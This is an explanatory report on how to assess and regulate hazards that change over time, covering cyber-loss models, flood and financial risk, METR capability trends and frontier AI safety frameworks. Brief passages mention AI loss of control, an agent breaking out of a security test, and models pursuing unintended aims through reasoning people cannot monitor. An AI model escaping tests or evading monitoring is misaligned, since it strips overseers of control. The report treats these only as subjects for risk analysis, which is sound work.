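| 0.1% (band 1) | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.26% | 1–2 |
| 0.5% (band 2) | 0.37% | 0.71% | 1.31% | 2–3 |
| 4% (band 3) | 2.96% | 5.68% | 10.48% | 3–4 |

The trial therefore doesn't support any particular band, and the starting band has to come from another source. The trial does suggest that help of this kind would probably not raise the risk by more than one band, because each band is about five times the one below and the top of the interval is 2.62.

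That conclusion is narrow. The researchers supplied the laboratory and a stock of materials and simplified some of the work, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain equipment or run a whole project. The participants were novices, not trained biologists. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they had no authority over the trial's design.

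### Cyber misuse and loss of control

Cyber misuse is closer to risk in Knight's sense. Criminals attack companies every day, and security firms, insurers and the police record how often they succeed and how much the damage costs. These records are incomplete because victims often don't report attacks, but they give analysts a starting figure from which to estimate how much AI changes the risk. Analysts have far fewer past cases to work from for the rarest attacks, such as one that shuts down a large power station.

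Loss of control of an AI system is harder to estimate because it has no baseline risk. For biological and cyber misuse, an analyst can estimate the risk without AI and multiply it by the effect of AI. For loss of control, the risk without AI is zero, so this method always gives zero.

The competing definitions of loss of control also create ambiguity in Stirling's sense. The worst forms of loss of control involve systems that nobody has built and that might act in ways nobody has imagined, which Stirling would call ignorance. Only narrower events, such as an agent breaking out of a security test, have recorded cases to count.

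### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers have estimated the chance of accidents with few or no precedents before. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Nobody had enough meltdowns to count, so the analysts split a meltdown into smaller failures, such as a broken pipe or a pump that fails to start, and combined their probabilities. For the warehouse, a forklift might puncture a drum once in ten years, half the punctures might be large enough for pesticide to reach the river, and the bund might fail one time in ten:

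0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or once in 200 years

This only works if the analyst can list the ways the system can fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits AI poorly, because general-purpose models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to adapt the method. Their assessor works through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. The procedure for each item is roughly as follows:

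1. Imagine that this item reaches the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible.
2. Write a scenario that leads step by step from the AI system to the harm.
3. Place the harm in one of six severity bands, from at least one death to more than 500 million.
4. Estimate the probability of each step, combine them, and place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which cover a factor of ten.
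5. Look up the risk level, from 0 to 9, in a table.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, a 4% chance that somebody misuses that ability if it exists, and a 1% chance that the misuse kills at least 40,000 people. The combined likelihood is 1 in 5,000, and the table gives a risk level of 5. If the second and third estimates could each be too high or too low by a factor of ten, the likelihood could be anywhere from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50. That is a ten-thousandfold range, but the risk level only varies from 4 to 7, which makes the uncertainty look fairly small.

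When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and then use the highest estimate that somebody can justify. The summary also reports the highest level in each group of scenarios, not the average. This avoids the problem with APRA's averages, where one fatal weakness could be hidden by several good scores. But adding scenarios can raise the highest level and never lower it, so a thorough assessment will tend to look worse than a less thorough one, and a developer that assesses its own model would have a reason to stop early.

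Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective, hard to validate and perhaps not reproducible, and that people are bad at distinguishing between very small probabilities. When they described their tool, it was a spreadsheet in initial user testing. Its most useful feature may be the log where assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each step, because it lets a later reader correct one step without redoing the rest.

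### A model of cyber losses

The research organisation SaferAI has gone further in producing actual numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that AI researchers often develop scenarios in one line of work and estimate probabilities in another. SaferAI's method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), joins the two. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state:

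1. They chose nine combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. They described each with four factors: the number of attackers, attacks per attacker per year, the chance of success, and the damage from each success. They divided the chance of success into the steps of an attack, all of which have to work.
3. They estimated the factors for a world without useful AI, from incident data, case studies and expert review.
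4. They chose two existing tests of AI hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, each with about 40 tasks.
5. They asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation on the resulting ranges to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs £200,000, so the yearly loss is £20 million. If AI raises every factor by 30%, the loss rises to about £57 million, because 1.3 to the power of four is nearly 2.9. Errors in the factors also multiply. If each factor could be twice or half its estimated value, the estimated loss could be 16 times too high or too low.

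Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across all of them. A company that tested only whether AI makes individual attacks more likely to succeed would therefore miss the part of the increase that comes from more attackers, more attempts or richer targets.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk could be more than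 ten times as large with the human estimates as with the model's. The estimated losses in the other scenarios may therefore be much too low, unless the human experts were too pessimistic.

The two tests are also an imperfect guide to real attacks, because neither covers deceiving people, which is how many attacks begin. The model assumes that no safeguards limit attackers' use of the AI system's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and say they published them so that experts could see where they disagree. This is a good reason to publish a number, since a critic can challenge "100 gangs" more precisely than "a significant threat".

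### How far to trust the experts

Each of these methods requires someone to estimate a number, so it matters how the estimates are collected. Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. For each question, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such answers from each expert. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

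Some experts gave odd answers. One estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than its baseline without it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI system was. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another.

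A group can agree and still be wrong, and the biology trial is a rare chance to check a forecast. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. These predictions were about five times the actual rate for the AI group and nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group. The predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is still within the researchers' interval for a typical task, but near the top. Participants also found growing cells much easier than the researchers had expected, so experts do not always err in the same direction.

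Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a remedy in which experts answer some questions with known answers, and the judgements of those who do well get more weight. For AI, it is hard to find enough such questions. Trials like this one could supply them if the researchers collect forecasts first, as Hong and colleagues did. But an expert who can predict how students perform in a laboratory may still be poor at predicting terrorism.

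Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, even though the EU's code of practice asks developers to use it. They also say that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so they are partly judging their own methods.

### Dark speculation

Experts can only estimate the probability of an event that somebody has described, so Carpenter and colleagues concentrate on the descriptions. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A regulator that relies on past records counts only the first group. For example, if past incidents occurred once every ten years and cost £1 million each, the average cost would be £100,000 a year. Adding one imagined event with a 1% yearly chance and a cost of £100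 million would raise the average to £1.1 million.

"Dark speculation" is a proposed process for imagining catastrophes and estimating their risk. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, including what causes them and what might have stopped them. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the likelihood and cost of each story. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the writers start again. The process is repeated to keep identifying catastrophes that nobody had imagined.

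It is sensible to keep the writers and underwriters apart. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. A writer who has spent a month describing a catastrophe is therefore probably not the right person to estimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to reduce some fears, because an underwriter can give a low probability to a frightening but implausible story.

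The mathematical part of the proposal adds up losses from events that arrive at random:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of catastrophes in a period and each Z is the cost of one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate and their costs are independent of one another. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, including imagined events gives better estimates than relying on history alone. The improvement depends on underwriters making reasonable estimates, which they would have to base on little data.

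Their precedent comes from the US terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One exercise described a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, down to the street corner, the time of day and the wind. Insurers can estimate their losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover near that corner. But the published question covers only those losses, not the likelihood of the attack. The exercise is therefore good evidence that underwriters could fill in the impact column for an AI catastrophe described in enough detail, but much weaker evidence that they could estimate its likelihood.

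## Hazards that change over time

A hazard is non-stationary if its underlying probabilities or consequences change over time. An estimate of its risk can therefore be right when the assessor makes it and wrong before the next review. Variation in outcomes does not by itself make a hazard non-stationary. A river can flood one spring and run low the next even if the chance of a flood is the same every year.

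### Why a score might change

Suppose the regulator changes the pesticide warehouse's entry from one spill every 200 years to one every 50. The hazard itself may have grown as frost cracked the bund. The owner may have cancelled repairs after seeing from the old score that the regulator was satisfied with the site. Or the warehouse may not have changed at all, and an inspector has noticed a crack that was always there. EPA likewise changed its figures for PFOA in drinking water because of new knowledge, since the chemical was as harmful in 2016 as in 2022.

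If frost is damaging the bund, the regulator should measure it more often. If the owner is reacting to scores, frequent scoring won't help much unless the regulator works out how the owner will respond to the next score. If the crack was always there, the old score was wrong, and the regulator should recheck other warehouses with the same kind of bund. A register entry therefore needs the reason for each change as well as the new score.

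### The hundred-year flood

Hydrologists have to take drift seriously because dams and flood walls last for decades. A hundred-year flood is one that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. It can happen two years running. Someone with a 30-year mortgage on a house at that flood level has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26

To estimate the size of a 100-year flood, a hydrologist takes the highest flow in each year of the record, fits a curve to those peaks, and reads off the flow that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. Few records cover a hundred years, so the estimate is often larger than any flood on record. The standard method also treats every year's peak as a draw from the same distribution, so a flood in 1950 counts for as much as one in 2020.

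*Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) argued that water planners could no longer assume stationarity, the idea that natural systems vary within an "unchanging envelope of variability". Dams and drainage had always disturbed rivers, but climate change was now altering rainfall, evaporation and river flow everywhere. The world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure designed on the assumption of stationarity. Zbigniew Kundzewicz, a co-author, said in the Potsdam Institute's *21st century water management* that the past had lost much of its value as a guide to the future.

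A small change in yearly risk can matter a great deal over the life of a building. If the yearly chance of the flood rises from 1% to 2%, the homeowner's chance of at least one such flood in 30 years rises from 26% to 45%.

### Why the old models may still predict better

A rise in a flood's yearly chance from 1% to 2% is hard to detect. A 50-year record has a 61% chance of containing no such flood if the yearly chance is 1%, and a 36% chance if it is 2%, so a town with no such flood on record could easily face either risk. Using every year's peak helps, but a non-stationary model, which allows the flood risk to change over time, still has to estimate a trend from the same short record, and a few wet years near the end can look like a trend.

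In *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017) fitted flood models to the first half of 1,250 US river records and used them to predict the second half. The stationary model, which assumes that flood risk stays constant, did better overall, and extending the trend into the future was rarely the best choice. Where people had physically altered the land or the river, the best approach was to use the trend to estimate the flood risk at the end of the first half, then assume that the risk would stay at that level.

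Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) similarly warn in *Stationarity is undead* that the extra parameters in a non-stationary model add uncertainty, and they say that a trend should have a physical explanation before anyone extrapolates it. A stationary model can predict better than a badly estimated trend even while the river is changing, so none of this refutes Milly and colleagues. The test also used past decades, when the climate had warmed less than it probably will during the life of a new dam.

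In practice, flood guidance compromises by keeping methods based on past records and dealing with change separately. The US Geological Survey's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (2018) keeps the stationary method as the standard and leaves analysts to deal with change case by case. In England, the Environment Agency tells developers to estimate the flood from past records and then add an allowance for climate change. The allowance was once a flat 20% on peak river flow and now varies by catchment and by how far ahead the developer is planning. Because the allowance is separate, the Agency can revise its climate assumptions without changing the river records.

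### Value-at-risk and the calm years

Traders respond to estimates of risk, whereas a river isn't affected by a flood forecast. The best-known estimate is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on no more than a small share of days, such as 1%. Banks usually calculate it from past price movements.

Suppose a bank holds £100 million of assets, and their daily changes over the past year had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.5%. If those changes follow a normal distribution, only 1% of days should bring a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations:

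2.33 × 0.5% × £100 million = about £1.2 million

Markets then become turbulent, and the standard deviation rises to 2%. The value-at-risk is now about £4.7 million, but the model still relies mostly on data from calm days, so its estimate takes months to catch up. A £3.5 million loss in one day should now occur about once in 25 trading days, but the calm-year model estimates about once in 3 billion years.

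Many banks used value-at-risk models before 2008. Lord Turner, the FSA's chairman, criticised them in *The Turner Review* (2009) for relying on short periods of observation, sometimes only about 12 months. A longer period is more likely to include a past crisis, but it makes the model slower to respond when conditions change. After the crisis, the Basel Committee required banks to also calculate a "stressed" value-at-risk from a year of heavy losses. This stops a calm period from lowering the whole capital requirement, although the next crisis may hit different assets.

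Risk estimates are rough even in good conditions. In *The myth of the riskometer*, the economist Jon Danielsson (2009) forecast value-at-risk for IBM shares, which he considered perhaps the easiest exercise of this kind. He reports that the result was accurate only to about 30% either way, depending on the model and assumptions.

### When everyone reacts to the same estimate

Danielsson's larger objection is that using a risk model changes the risk. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses the term in its title for shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself. Its example is the Millennium Bridge in London, which opened on 10 June 2000 and began to sway so violently that some pedestrians clung to the rails.

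Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step. If people walk at random, these pushes mostly cancel out, so the engineers presumably thought they could safely ignore them. But when the bridge moved, everybody adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. Tests found that the sway grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, then increased sharply when ten more joined them. Engineers could not have predicted this increase from measurements taken with 100 people on the bridge.

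Value-at-risk limits can have the same effect in a market. If the invented bank must keep its value-at-risk to £2 million or less, it can hold about £172 million of its assets in the calm year, but only £43 million when the standard deviation quadruples. One bank can sell that much without trouble. If many banks hold the same assets and use similar models, they all sell at once, prices fall further, measured risk rises again, and the limits require more sales. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, describes this pattern in the crisis of 2007–9.

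An earlier example is the US stock market crash of Monday 19 October 1987. Funds worth about $100 billion, or 3% of the market, followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which meant selling shares as prices fell. Between 14 and 16 October the market dropped by about 10%. Under their models, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares by then, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so much of the selling was still to come when the market opened on the 19th.

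Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe the result as a fixed point, the level at which the risk people perceive and the risk they cause are equal. As a simplified example, suppose outside news alone would move prices by 1% on a typical day, and each percentage point of perceived risk leads to trading that adds another half a point:

risk = 1% + 0.5 × risk, so risk = 2%

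If traders react more strongly, and each point adds 0.8 instead of 0.5, the risk is 5%, even though the news is the same. A supervisor who studied only the news would miss most of that risk.

Rules can strengthen the loop. UK life insurers had to show that they would stay solvent if share prices fell by another 25%. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks, and in 2002 the FSA weakened it so that insurers would not have to sell shares into a falling market. These changes were probably wise, but they relaxed a safeguard in the conditions it was designed for. Danielsson (2003) warned that Basel II, the plan to tie banks' capital more closely to measured risk, could increase the risk of the whole system for similar reasons.

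### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a given scenario, such as a deep recession, and whether it would still have enough capital. Nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is, so the method also suits hazards without a reliable probability.

US regulators tested 19 large banks in 2009 and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The harsher scenario used an average unemployment rate of 8.9% for that year, but the actual rate was 9.3%. The test still helped to calm the markets, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital that banks could not raise themselves. European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

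Those tests mostly assessed how each bank would cope if everyone else carried on as before. Danielsson and Shin had already argued that this repeats the bridge engineers' mistake, and that a test should include other people's reactions to the shock. The Bank of England tried this in its *System-wide exploratory scenario*, which ended in 2024. About 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, told the Bank what they would do in a severe market shock. The Bank then worked out the combined effect of those actions and put the results back to the firms.

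This is an improvement because a firm that plans to sell a bond may learn that its expected buyers are planning to sell too. But it relies on firms predicting their own behaviour in a panic, and somebody still has to think of the right scenario. If regulators use much the same scenario every year, banks can also choose assets that do well in it.

### How fast measures of AI move

For AI, the most widely used measure of drift is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long human experts take to complete tasks. METR gives an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent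 can work alone.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its existing task set had too few tasks that the best models could not do.

METR has since added tasks that would take people much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. The models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered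 none of them useful.

The estimated speed of growth depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America describes the original trend as a doubling every four months.

The horizons themselves are less certain than how fast they double. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and about 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set it introduced in January 2026. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent figures by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor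 of 2.3 in either direction, but it would not affect the doubling time because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

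The rate of progress may also be changing. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

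In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company to argue that the horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Both could be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real research is messier. An assessor should use whichever measure is closer to the harm in question. METR's tasks are probably the better guide to attacks on computer systems, which have a clearer test of success than research programmes do.

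Company ratings can also change between yearly reviews. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a newly launched model as "High" for cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the top level (*Path to Astra*). This interval doesn't give a growth rate, because the levels are ordinal and the first rating partly reflected caution. But a register entry of "High" made in February and reviewed a year later would have been out of date for the last five months.

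### How often to review

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then after *T* months it has grown by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

With a doubling time of four months, a yearly review is out by a factor of 2^3, or 8, just before the next one. To find how often to review, the assessor chooses the largest acceptable error, *r*, and solves for the interval:

T = d × log₂(r)

For an error of at most 1.5, that is 4 × 0.585, or about 2.3 months. The answer changes a good deal with the doubling time:

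| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in a year | Longest interval for an error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 115 days |
| 130.8 days (METR, since 2023) | 1.6 times | 6.9 times | 77 days |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 71 days |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 times | 17 times | 52 days |
| 2 months (if the pace doubled) | 2.8 times | 64 times | 36 days |

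The interval starts when the assessor collects the data. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, which adds little error. A government that took six months to write and approve an assessment would publish a figure that was already out by a factor of 2.8, so it could never meet the target of 1.5, however often it published. It could reduce the error by forecasting growth since the data were collected, but Luke and colleagues' river records give reason to be cautious about extrapolating trends.

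### Capability and risk

The table shows how quickly a measure of capability goes out of date. A time horizon eight times as long doesn't mean eight times as much expected harm, because capability is not the same as risk.

In an invented example, an attack would take a human expert eight hours, and a model's chance of completing it is *h* ÷ (*h* + 8), where *h* is the model's time horizon in hours. When the horizon grows from 1 hour to 8, the chance rises from 11% to 50%. When it grows eightfold again, to 64 hours, the chance rises only to 89%. The same growth in capability multiplies the chance by 4.5 the first time and by less than 2 the second.

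The harm also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to attack somebody, and how well the targets defend themselves. If the developer keeps the model away from the public, the risk from criminals may barely change. If somebody steals it, the risk could jump overnight with no change in capability. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, so the risk might fall for a well-run company while it rises for a hospital with old software. A new capability reading is therefore a reason to reopen the risk assessment, but the assessor still has to redo the rest of it.

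### Triggers and expiry dates

A regulator can name events that require a new assessment, rather than relying on fixed review dates. For the warehouse, these could be a new owner, a new compound, or a spill at a similar site. The EU's Seveso III directive on major chemical hazards requires the operator of a high-hazard site to review its safety report at least every five years, and also after a major accident at the site or when new facts or technical knowledge justify it.

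Triggers use few resources while nothing happens, but they work only if the event comes before the harm and somebody notices and reports it. A takeover is a good trigger because it is public and usually happens well before standards slip. A spill comes too late to be a good trigger for the town that drinks the water, although it may help the next town. A list of trigger events can also miss gradual change. Frost, for example, widens a crack a little every winter, but no single winter's damage seems to justify an inspection.

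An expiry date works even if nobody notices that the hazard has changed. The assessment or permit lapses on a fixed day unless somebody renews it, so whoever wants to keep it has to do the work. An expired score would at least show as missing, whereas the Environment Agency put sites it had not inspected in its best compliance band.

Putting an expiry date on a permission works only if the regulator can finish the new assessment in time or is willing to let the permission lapse. EU approvals for the active ingredients of pesticides have expiry dates, and the approval for the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022. The EU's scientific agencies had not finished their review, so the European Commission extended the approval by a year. It then renewed the approval until 2033. The extension was fairer to the manufacturers than ending the approval because of official delays. But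 if late reviews regularly lead to extensions, products can stay on the market under old assessments despite the expiry dates.

### Adaptive pathways

A planner who doesn't know how fast a hazard will change can prepare several responses and decide in advance what would justify moving from one to the next. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) sets out a method for this. The planner works out the conditions under which each measure stops being adequate, then chooses measurements, called signposts, that show when those conditions are approaching.

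The signpost has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a town's flood wall is high enough for 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, a replacement takes 15 years to build, and the sea could rise by as much as 2 centimetres a year. The town should start building the replacement when the rise reaches 30 centimetres, since the sea could rise another 30 during construction.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* plan for London (2012) works this way. The Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and fully reviews the plan every ten years. After the first review, in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It didn't have to start again because it had already planned what to build.

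Exponential growth makes the signpost much lower in relation to the threshold. If new safeguards take *L* months to prepare and capability doubles every *d* months, work has to begin at:

signpost = threshold × 2^(−L/d)

With six months of preparation and a doubling time of four months, the signpost is about 35% of the threshold. For an invented threshold of 40 hours on METR's scale, the signpost is 14 hours, or 5 hours if the doubling time falls to two months. If the threshold were 100 hours and the doubling time four months, the signpost would be 35 hours, which METR could not have measured reliably in May 2026.

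The method therefore needs a measure that still works at the signpost, a good estimate of how long preparations take, and a threshold in the right place. The uncertainty in METR's horizons, a factor of 2.3, could use up all the preparation time. The method also needs people who will act when the measure reaches the signpost, perhaps years after others wrote the plan. If crossing a signpost is expensive, firms have a reason to stay just below it, as banks do when they shrink their balance sheets for the last week of December.

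### "Really responsive" regulation

Triggers and signposts cover only the changes that somebody thought of beforehand. Black and Baldwin call it "model myopia" when officials keep relying on an old set of risk indicators and fail to respond to anything outside it. An official has little reason to report a danger that the framework doesn't mention if following the framework is safest for their career.

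"Really Responsive Regulation" recommends that regulators consider five things: how firms behave and think, the institutions around them, how different regulatory tools affect one another, how well the regime is working, and changes in any of these. Regulators should consider them separately for each of their tasks, which are detecting problems, designing rules, enforcing them, checking the results and revising the approach. A firm that hides information from inspectors may still fix a problem promptly once they find it, so a single score for its attitude would mislead them about at least one of those tasks.

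Some of this is easy to put into practice. During the financial crisis, Canada's OSFI set up an emerging risks committee of supervisors and senior managers, so that someone who noticed a new danger at one bank could report it there. Random inspections can also uncover new risks, but Black and Baldwin think they counter model myopia only if inspectors set aside their usual checklist. Comparing this year's scores with last year's is much less useful, because it tests the system only on the risks already in it. It is better to check old assessments to see whether the risks that supervisors expected appeared.

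Considering how regulatory tools interact helps address how firms react to regulation, which faster reviews don't. Two Australian financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, supervise overlapping groups of firms. APRA relied on close supervision and seldom used formal penalties, while ASIC had moved towards deterrence. An Australian lawyer joked that firms gave APRA the information it asked for, but called their lawyers when ASIC asked. This is only an anecdote, but responding to a new hazard with heavier fines could plausibly make firms less willing to share information about the next one.

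Black and Baldwin admit that their approach may look daunting but argue that regulatory failure costs far more. That is probably true of a banking crisis, but it doesn't help a small regulator decide which of the five things to neglect when it can't afford all of them. The approach also depends on regulators being able to act on what they learn. Many cannot make their own rules and have to wait for a legislature. If a new law takes two years and the capability it covers doubles every four months, that capability will be 64 times as great when the law arrives.

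## How frontier AI risk is assessed today

Legislatures are slow, so most assessments of frontier AI still follow rules that the developers wrote for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Six others that had made the promise, including France's Mistral AI, had not. Laws in Europe and the United States now rely on these frameworks.

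### From a short list of risks to a release

The frameworks differ in wording, but the method usually has five steps:

1. The developer names a few severe risks. Most track between two and four, usually from a group that includes weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. For each risk it sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards.
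3. It tests its models to see whether any has reached a threshold.
4. If one has, the developer adds safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model, filters on its answers and checks on who may use it.
5. Senior managers decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A risk is listed only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Gradual harms therefore tend to be left out, much as chronic risks were from the UK's national register. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, is unusually specific. A model reaches it if progress like that from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. An internal advisory group reviews the test results, but OpenAI's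 leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and machine-learning research. It also has exploratory levels for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. These levels are based on whether the model could reason towards such aims in ways that people cannot monitor. The company recommends a degree of security against theft for each level, using a scale from the research institute RAND.

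Anthropic has moved furthest from the five steps. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, places much more emphasis on regular Risk Reports, which explain how the threats, the models' capabilities and the safeguards fit together, and assess the overall level of risk.

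Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Capabilities are doubling every few months, so the difference between three months and six matters a good deal. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable" and says are not hard commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of them, by launching ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether goals like these have been met, but they learn little from this about how much risk remains.

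The same month, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This is a useful check because a company that describes its own overall risk has an interest in the conclusion.

All three companies depend on the quality of their tests. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than a determined user will have later, so a model can fail a test it could otherwise have passed. Timing is also a problem, because seven of the twelve frameworks contained almost no commitment to test at regular intervals. Naver, a South Korean company, was an exception, promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

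### Capability in place of likelihood

Older safety rules often express acceptable risk as a frequency. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the annual risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

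A capability threshold doesn't account for how often harm is likely to occur, so a model that only 50 vetted security firms can use falls on the same side of it as an equally capable model that anyone can use. Developers consider access when they choose safeguards, but they can't use the threshold to determine how much safeguarding is enough.

A risk tolerance could supply that. Stelling and colleagues suggest the form "less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year seriously try to use a model for a large cyberattack, and that anyone who gets past the safeguards has a 0.1% chance of causing that much damage. If the safeguards stop 90% of them, 20 people get through and the yearly chance is about 2%, which exceeds the tolerance. If the safeguards stop 95%, ten get through and the chance is about 1%. The developer therefore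 needs safeguards that stop at least 95% of attempts, and it can test whether they do.

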